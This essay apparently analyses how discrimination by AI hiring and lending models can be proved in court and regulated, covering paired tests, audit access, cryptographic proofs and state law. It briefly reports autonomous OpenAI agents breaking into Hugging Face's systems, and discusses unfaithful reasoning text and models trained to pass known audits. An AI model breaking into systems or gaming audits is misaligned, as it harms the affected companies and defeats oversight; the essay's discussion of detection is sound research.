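Evidence from a model normally reaches an American jury through an expert witness. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check an expert's method before the jury hears the testimony. A judge can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, amended in 2023, requires the side offering an expert to show that the method and its application are more likely than not reliable, whether the expert is presenting a vendor's bias audit or a plaintiff's. Some states use the older *Frye* test, under which judges consider only general acceptance.

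Rule 702 governs experts, so it does not clearly apply when someone without expertise presents a program's output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. In 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707, which would have held such "machine-generated" evidence to the expert standard. The proposal received two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026).

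The rule is not in force and may never be. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to advance it and redrafted it for further study. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" because many commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced its output, though in exceptional cases other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

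The draft's commentary is still a useful guide to what judges may ask. It suggests checking whether the system has been validated in circumstances like those of the case, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether the opponent has had access. The table applies these questions and the *Daubert* criteria to the main kinds of evidence about a model's reasons.

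| Evidence | Testing against known answers | Error rate | Acceptance | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired tests | Good: one search built on them found 34 of 40 secretly planted biases | The tester sets the false-alarm rate and can measure random variation with reruns | Long use in studies of hiring and housing | The files, the prompt or the model differ from the real ones |
| Feature attribution | Exact for points systems; for complex models, an expert can check it by changing the named factors | No general rate | Common in lending, but the methods often disagree | Another method or comparison group gives other reasons |
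| Reasoning text | Planted hints show that models often omit causes | Varies by model and factor; Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that flipped with it | Researchers do not treat it as a complete record | The text may justify a decision that something else caused |
| Causal abstraction | Works on small networks with known procedures | Accuracy depends on the chosen swaps; no known rate for hiring or credit | A research method whose specialists disagree about misleading results | The search may have created the effect it reports |

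Paired tests are the most likely to survive a challenge. Courts are familiar with their statistics, and the other side can repeat the tests. The argument will mostly be about how closely the test matched the real decision. For a single refusal, the expert would also have to admit how wide the range of possible answers is.

An expert who relies on feature attribution should expect the opponent to run a different method and get a different list of factors. The expert can best prepare by choosing the comparison before seeing the results. Rerunning the file with the listed factors changed is a kind of paired test, so a judge may find it more persuasive than the attribution itself.

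A judge might admit a chain of thought for one purpose and exclude it for another. If a manager read the model's remark about maternity leave before rejecting a woman, her lawyer can offer the log to show what the manager knew, whether or not the text correctly describes the model's calculation. If the employer offers a different log to prove that the model rejected her for a missing licence, it is using the text as it would use an expert's explanation, and it should have to show that the text is reliable. The evidence on unstated factors suggests that showing this would be difficult.

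Evidence from causal abstraction would be the hardest to get admitted. A judge would have good grounds to exclude it unless a paired test found the same effect, even if the expert had fixed the search in advance and also run it on a random network for comparison.

### Proving that a fairer model exists

The last step of a disparate impact case, showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, can be the most expensive. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) offer a cheaper method, in which the plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory model as accurate as the employer's is possible without building one.

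For any given gap in selection rates between two groups, there is a lowest prediction error that a model of a certain size can achieve. On a graph with error on the vertical axis and the gap on the horizontal axis, these lowest errors form a curve called the Pareto frontier. Reducing the gap for a model on the curve means making more errors, but if a model lies above the curve, the gap can be reduced without more errors, so a less discriminatory alternative exists.

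Finding this curve directly would mean training many large models. The researchers instead derived a formula for how an upper bound on the curve moves as models and datasets grow. A plaintiff's expert trains as few as seven small models, estimates the formula's unknown constants from them, and extrapolates to the size of the employer's model. If the employer's model has a 15-point gap and the formula predicts that an equally accurate model could have an 8-point gap, the employer has room to improve. The true curve may lie below the upper bound, so any error should favour the employer as long as the assumptions hold.

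The expert needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and of how much data its developer used. A court may be more willing to order disclosure of these than of the model's weights. But the formula covers only one measure of error and one of fairness, and the researchers tested it on synthetic data. A judge applying *Daubert* would want to see it work on real hiring or lending records. An employer could also argue that a point on a graph is not an alternative it refused to adopt.

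When an employer simply gives CVs to a commercial language model, it may be easier for the plaintiff's expert to run the same applications through another model, or through the same model with a different prompt, and compare the gap between groups and the quality of the shortlist. Neither test shows why the original model rejected anyone, so these tests help only where disparate impact liability still exists.

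### Whether algorithms help or hurt plaintiffs

Two essays published in the same journal in September 2026 disagree about what this means for discrimination law. Kim and Eisler think disparate impact law works better for algorithms than for human decision-makers. Because a model applies the same process to everyone, an expert can run it on a large population, measure the disparity and test alternatives. Nobody can rerun a manager's judgment, which varies with mood and fatigue. Kim and Eisler cite a study that found consistent racial and gender disparities in language models' evaluations of about 361,000 résumés.

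Kim and Eisler also think that a model solves a problem that defeated the plaintiffs in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). About 1.5 million women had tried to sue together over pay and promotion, but thousands of managers had made the decisions, and the Supreme Court found no common practice. A screening model is almost by definition a common practice, and the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* called Workday's recommendation system a "unified policy". Kim and Eisler say that few plaintiffs have won such cases because applicants don't know that a model screened them and can't see how it treated anyone else. They want new ways to detect disparities and see little need for new substantive law.

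Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, are much less hopeful. They argue that when a model reproduces racial disparities through proxies that nobody chose, the bans on intentional discrimination and racial classification are both unlikely to apply. That leaves disparate impact, which the government and the courts are weakening. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional and that ECOA does not create disparate impact liability. The office advises the executive branch, and its opinions do not bind courts.

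Banks and colleagues worry more about the Supreme Court. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), the Court sharply narrowed the Voting Rights Act's test for discriminatory results and focused it on present-day intentional discrimination. The case concerned electoral districts and did not change Title VII. But Congress had written an explicit effects test into the voting statute, so they doubt that vaguer provisions elsewhere would do better.

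The essays conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because one is mainly about finding disparities and the other about whether finding them will matter. Kim and Eisler are right that a model is easier to test than a manager. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, whose shortlists changed from run to run, had average scores stable enough to measure. Kim and Eisler are less convincing when they suggest that the Court's retreat clears the way for claims against algorithms. The narrow view of disparate impact that they expect to survive treats it as a way of exposing hidden intent. A model can produce a large disparity without any hidden intent, so a defendant could concede the disparity and still win.

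Their argument that opacity doesn't matter also applies only to effects. A plaintiff in a car-loan case under the 2026 credit rule has to prove the reason, which is harder when one set of weights can respond to a name, a college and a dialect at once. But being able to rerun a model easily helps her too. Banks and colleagues call the intent standard unworkable for AI because complex systems are hard to explain, but a plaintiff can show that changing a name changes a network's decisions, and that the company knew, without explaining the network. Their pessimism seems better founded for a model that responds to neighbourhood or shopping habits, because a paired test then leaves the legal question open.

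Both essays describe a legal risk for a company that finds a disparity and tries to correct it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better than Black ones, and the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of those who had passed. Banks and colleagues fear that an employer could face the same claim if it retrains or replaces a screening model to narrow a racial gap. The risk should be smaller for an employer whose paired tests show that names change the scores, because stopping the model from responding to names treats every applicant alike, whatever the effect on the gap.

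## What regulators could demand of companies that deploy frontier models

Regulators have to match each duty to a company that can carry it out. An employer that wants to know whether applicants' names change its model's scores usually controls only part of the system. As the deployer, it has the applications, its hiring records and often the prompt. The developer has the weights and can update or withdraw the model. Sometimes a software vendor comes between them and keeps its own prompt secret.

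### Why testing the bare model is not enough

A developer can test its model for discrimination before selling access to it, but deployers choose settings that can change the result. Suppose a model gives one CV a 55 per cent probability of rejection under a woman's name and 45 per cent under a man's. If the software picks answers in proportion to their probabilities, the woman's name raises the rejection rate by 10 percentage points. If the employer sets the software to pick the likelier answer every time, the same model with the same weights always rejects the woman's version and never the man's, a gap of 100 points.

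*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways a system can pass a fairness test and then discriminate in use. A model can meet a common fairness measure by performing equally well for every group, while its output leads an employer to select fewer Black and Hispanic candidates than white ones. Results from a single exchange may not hold in a longer conversation, and users can change a model's fairness by adjusting its sampling settings. Karvonen and Marks found that the instructions against bias they tried stopped working once they added realistic details about the employer to the prompt.

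The deployed system also includes the people who read the output. Under Colorado's draft rules on automated decisions, the state would presume that a model influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the model's output and the outcome was consistent with it. The US Chamber of Commerce objects that a trained reviewer may have reached the same conclusion independently (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The objection is fair, but a company could settle the question by hiding the model's score from recruiters for a random sample of applications and seeing whether they advance different people.

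### Records that allow a rerun

The cheapest demand is that deployers keep the records needed to repeat a decision: the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings, the file as the model received it, everything the model returned, and what the recruiter or loan officer then did. A CV, a prompt and an answer rarely exceed 20 kilobytes of text, so a million applications fill about 20 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping them for three years would cost about $15. Scanned documents and backups would multiply that figure, but it would still be small. Security costs more, because a store of loan files attracts thieves. Privacy law may also require the company to delete the files after a certain time.

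Without records of this kind, nobody can run the tests that might show why a model rejected someone. The records alone do not show the reason, and they can be incomplete even when the deployer is not at fault. A developer may change the model without changing the product's name, and some developers give customers only a summary of the chain of thought.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires deployers to keep, for three years, the records reasonably necessary to show that they complied. The bill gives version identifiers and change logs as examples but does not mention prompts, inputs or outputs. A lender could therefore keep every record the bill names and still be unable to rerun a decision to refuse a loan. The duties on developers apply only to technology that they market, configure or license for decisions such as lending and hiring. A developer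 that sells general access to a frontier model, and never advertises it for hiring, may owe no documentation to an employer that uses it to hire. The employer would have to get the information by contract, and few employers have much bargaining power over a frontier developer.

### Paired tests with published margins of error

Regulators could also require paired tests on the real system, with its own prompt, settings and cutoffs, before a company starts using it and whenever any of these change. A deployer or vendor can run these tests without the developer's help. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged $5 per million tokens (word pieces) of input and $25 per million tokens of output. At those prices, a run with 3,000 tokens of input costs 4 cents if the model writes 1,000 tokens and 26.5 cents if it reasons for 10,000.

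| Test | Runs | Cost with short answers | Cost with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 870 pairs, to detect a gap of 3 points | 1,740 | $70 | $460 |
| 7,800 pairs, to detect a gap of 1 point | 15,600 | $620 | $4,100 |
| One applicant's file, 1,000 runs under each of two names | 2,000 | $80 | $530 |

The costs are proportional to the developer's prices. An employer that tested six characteristics separately in each of ten kinds of job, looking for gaps of 1 point, would pay sixty times the figure in the second row, or between about $37,000 and $250,000. Testing the average gap across all ten jobs would cost a tenth of that. For a single test, paying an analyst to prepare realistic files will usually cost more than running the model.

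Companies should have to publish the margin of error with the result. If the two decisions differ in a share *d* of *n* pairs, and the net gap is *g*, the margin is about

1.96 × √((*d* − *g*²)/*n*).

If decisions differ in 10 per cent of pairs and the differences favour each side equally, the margin of error is 6.2 percentage points either way with 100 pairs, 2.1 with 870 and 0.7 with 7,800. A company that tested only 100 pairs could truthfully report no significant difference, even though its data would also fit a gap of 5 points. If the regulator required the whole margin to lie within 1 point of zero, a company with a fair system would have a reason to test more pairs.

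Such a test measures how much the changed attribute affects that system's decisions. It misses proxies that nobody thought to change. It can also fail if the company recognises the test and treats it differently from real applications. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) illustrate this problem in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer who answered some of the auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at detecting this, however many queries the auditor made, scoring 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection. Adding the model's raw scores and all its internal layers raised the average to roughly 0.7. Those classifiers had only five inputs, so the figures may not carry over to language models, but a language model's bare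 "reject" would be just as hard to authenticate.

An auditor could reduce this risk without access to the weights by submitting pairs of invented applications through the employer's ordinary website, mixed in with real ones. The details would have to vary enough that nobody noticed the pairs.

The same study suggests that auditors who trust the answers and want to measure the gap between two groups' average results should ask for more queries before they ask for the weights. In a separate experiment, Goyal and colleagues estimated such a gap. More queries generally reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's own program was large enough to use them, while access to the internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

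### Frozen versions and rerun rights

When a borrower complains a year after a refusal, the lender may have moved to another model and the developer may have withdrawn the old one. Regulators could require that a model version used for hiring or lending remain available for as long as people can sue over its decisions. An auditor or court could then run the borrower's archived file through it many times, both unaltered and with one line changed.

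A deployer that uses an open-weight model can meet this demand itself by keeping a copy, but if the model is closed, only the developer can meet it. Storing the weights is cheap, and in November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep those of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It did not promise to run them for outside investigators, which is expensive. If an old model needed 64 rented chips at $3 an hour each, running it for a day would cost about $4,600. That is too much to spend continuously on every old model but reasonable for a session used to investigate many complaints at once.

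Regulators could require developers to keep a frozen copy of any model used to make decisions, along with the filters and hidden instructions around it. This is probably the most useful duty they could place on developers, because without the original model nobody can measure how it treated an applicant's file. A frozen model's answers still vary between runs, so rerunning the file under different names gives a refusal rate for each name but can't reproduce the original decision.

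### Supervised access to the weights

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum and notes that black-box results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests of non-discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning. A developer that knows the test can also train the model to pass it without correcting the flaw.

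The access an investigator needs depends on the claim being tested. Queries alone can prove that a woman's name lowers a score. But neutralising the race direction inside the network could provide evidence that queries cannot about whether a model marks down a college for its teaching or for the race of its graduates.

Casper and colleagues propose ways to give such access while keeping the weights on the developer's computers. Auditors could develop their analyses on a mock version, then submit them through an interface that runs them on the model but prevents copying. They could also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, would reduce the risk further.

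In practice, developers still decide who gets access to their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals as highly limited. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access and suggests the fullest mainly for major jumps in capability or decisions about release. Neither paper addresses discrimination claims, which developers would probably consider less urgent.

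A recent safety investigation gives an idea of the terms developers prefer. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI said that outside evaluators should have editorial independence. But the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work.

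Observing the audit is a reasonable precaution against theft, but the company under investigation should not choose the auditor, the questions or which findings are published. A regulator would have to set those terms in advance. Few people can do this work and its methods can mislead, so regulators should reserve it for serious disputes that paired tests do not resolve.

### A certificate of permissible reasons

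The most ambitious demand would be a certificate that a model's internal reasons were lawful. Only the developer or someone else with the model's weights could attempt one, and nobody can honestly issue one at present. Orgad, Barez and colleagues note in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that most methods for studying networks need direct access to weights and internal states. Much of the research uses small models and simple tasks, and many studies of language models examine only the prediction of the next word.

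An internal test that works on familiar cases may also fail on new ones. Goyal and colleagues trained programs to detect lies from the internal states of four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With the most data and access, the programs averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds, on the same scale as before. A detector for racial reasoning that worked on names might fail on dialect, and a certificate would have to cover every proxy, including those nobody has thought of.

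A company could honestly certify a narrower claim, such as that between two dates, with a given prompt and model version, changing applicants' names moved the pass rate by less than 1 percentage point. Employers might present even this as proof that their decisions were lawful. The Colorado General Assembly addressed that problem by providing that compliance with its statute is no defence to a claim under other laws.

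### Proving which program ran

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposed that a company use cryptography to commit to its decision program in advance. The company would run the program through a calculation that produces a short string of characters, then publish the string. Any other program would almost certainly produce a different string, so the company could not switch programs later without someone noticing.

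After each decision, the company would issue a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that lets anyone check that the committed program, run on the applicant's file, gives the stated result, without revealing anything else about the program. If the program uses random numbers, the company can commit to those too, so that it cannot rerun an unwanted applicant's file until the answer is no. The proof would also prevent the substitution that Goyal and colleagues simulated, in which the company returns the answer to a different file.

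Only someone with the model's weights can produce a cryptographic proof that the model made a given decision, and the proof takes far more computation than the decision itself. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported proving a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. An ordinary run of such a model takes seconds, and frontier models are much larger. A regulator could reduce the computation needed by having the company commit to every decision and then prove a random sample.

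The proof establishes which program ran, but not whether its reasons were lawful. If the lender in the segregated town committed to model B, which is discriminatory, and applied it consistently, every proof would pass the check, including the one for the high earner whom the lender refused because of her group.

A lender can also prove facts about the program's behaviour, for example that it gives the same answer when only the group field changes. This is a paired test whose result nobody can fake, and it exposes none of the lender's secrets. But Model A would pass it, as it would any paired test on group, because it ignores that field, and a court would still have to decide whether the lender could use neighbourhood. The proof also covers only the file that the program received, so it would not reveal whether an employee had altered the file beforehand or ignored the result afterwards.

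### Letting a readable rule decide

A company can have the language model fill in a form with permitted facts, such as licences and dates of employment, and leave the decision to a short rule that anyone can read. The deployer or vendor can build this without the developer's cooperation.

The remaining risk is in how the model fills in the form. Suppose an electrician needs 50 points for an interview, and the rule gives 20 for a licence and 5 for each year of experience. An applicant has a licence and six years of experience, two of them at her father's firm. With a man's name on the CV, the model counts all six years, which gives 20 + 30 = 50 points and an interview. With her own name on it, the model treats the two years as helping out in the family business and counts only the other four, which gives 20 + 20 = 40 points.

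This bias is easier to catch than bias in an overall judgment of suitability, because the form has right answers. The company can make the model quote the passage behind each entry, and a person can check the entry against it. An auditor can also run paired tests on the entries, which will reveal a missing two years even when the omission doesn't change the final decision.

The advantage disappears if the form requires judgments. The model has far more discretion when rating "leadership" than when recording a start date, so regulators would have to examine the fields as well as the rule. The rule can also contain proxies or have an unjustified disparate impact. And it excludes anything the form has no field for, which may hurt people with unusual careers and removes much of the reason for using a frontier model. The tradeoff seems worthwhile for consumer credit, where lenders already use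 points systems and must give reasons, but probably not for senior jobs.

Colorado's law could give this design less scrutiny than it needs. The law exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, and the Chamber wants the state to exempt "if-then" cutoff rules as well. Crenshaw argues, correctly, that such rules exercise no discretion, but the model that supplies their facts does. If Colorado grants the request, it should make clear that the exemption does not cover the model's extraction of those facts.

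### Secrecy, sensitive data and cost

Companies object that these duties would expose trade secrets. Crenshaw opposes a draft Colorado rule that would entitle applicants to see their final score or rank, arguing that competitors or fraudsters could use scores to work out how a model operates. With enough scores, they might well succeed. But the results of a paired test reveal very little about a model, and the regulator can keep the test files confidential. The objection is stronger against access to weights, but it justifies supervising that access rather than refusing it completely.

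If every test result became public, lenders might run only the tests the law requires. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) encourages lenders to look for problems by making the results of some voluntary self-tests privileged if the lender corrects any likely violation. A regulator could publish the results of required tests and keep the existing privilege for voluntary ones.

Companies can still run some tests for discrimination when they face limits on collecting protected characteristics. A lender that cannot ask applicants their race will struggle to measure disparities in its outcome records, but it can run paired tests on invented files without knowing anyone's race. It needs real data only to check that the invented files resemble its applicants and to look for proxies. An independent body could hold that data so that the people making decisions never see it.

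The burden on small deployers is a stronger objection. Crenshaw complains that Colorado has published no quantitative estimate of its rules' cost, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The model runs would cost little, but a firm that hires five people a year has no statistician to design the test. Its vendor could test each standard configuration once and share the results with all its customers. A customer would need a new test only after changing the prompt, the cutoff or the settings. Regulators could also supply ready-made test files and software for common types of jobs and loans.

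Regulators have limited resources too. The Colorado General Assembly gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 to implement the statute in its first fiscal year, assuming the work would require less than half of one additional employee. That much extra staff could rerun a few suspicious cases but could not read a long report from every employer in the state. Short test results in a standard format would therefore be more useful than essays about risk management.

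### The case for leaving it to the courts

*The Litigation Solution* argues against regulating how companies design AI systems. It claims that nobody can define and remove bias in advance without sacrificing accuracy, privacy or innovation, and that detailed mandates favour large companies that can afford to comply. It proposes that courts instead apply existing discrimination law to models' decisions and deal with harms as they arise.

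The argument is persuasive against rules that prescribe a particular measure of fairness. Under *Ames* and *Ricci*, such a rule could even push employers into unlawful decisions. The argument is much weaker against duties to keep records and allow reruns, because those duties leave the design to the company and the definition of discrimination to the courts. Litigation depends on them, since a rejected applicant rarely knows that a model treated her differently, and by the time she sues, the employer may have deleted the prompt and the developer may have retired the model. An employer that acted lawfully also benefits, because it can rerun her file and show that her name made no difference.

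Requiring paired tests before deployment burdens companies that nobody has accused of anything. The justification is that one faulty configuration can cause thousands of people to be rejected before the first lawsuit. That reasoning is strong for a vendor that screens millions of applications but weak for a shop that uses a chatbot to sort twenty CVs, so the duty to test should depend on the number of people affected.

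### Federal policy towards state AI laws

The federal government is unlikely to impose any of these duties soon, and for the past year it has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the main steps. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it.

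None of these steps is a statute, and an executive order cannot void a state law. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that the FTC has no power to override state laws either. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states have continued to legislate.

In the main court test, the AI company xAI sued over Colorado's original act in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the department argued that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes would in effect force companies to consider race, sex and religion, which would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado replaced the act in May, before any court ruled. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that month that xAI's suit could still delay the new version.

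The equal-protection argument would be much weaker against a paired-test requirement, because a company can pass such a test without balancing its results by race.

Congress could decide whether federal law overrides state AI laws, but has not. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a House draft in June 2026 that would override state laws for three years. The two now sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which Broadband Breakfast describes as narrower than the president's measures. It would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, but would preserve generally applicable laws and rules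 for deployers. In November Trahan, whose party takes control of the House in January, called for a version that would let more protective state laws stand.

Under the bill's current wording, a state could probably still make employers and lenders keep their prompts and run paired tests. A requirement that developers open their models to outside auditors would be at much greater risk. A duty to preserve old versions might be too, if a court regarded it as part of an audit. States could avoid some of this risk by regulating the purchase instead, for example by forbidding lenders to use a model for credit decisions unless its developer had agreed by contract to keep that version available for reruns.
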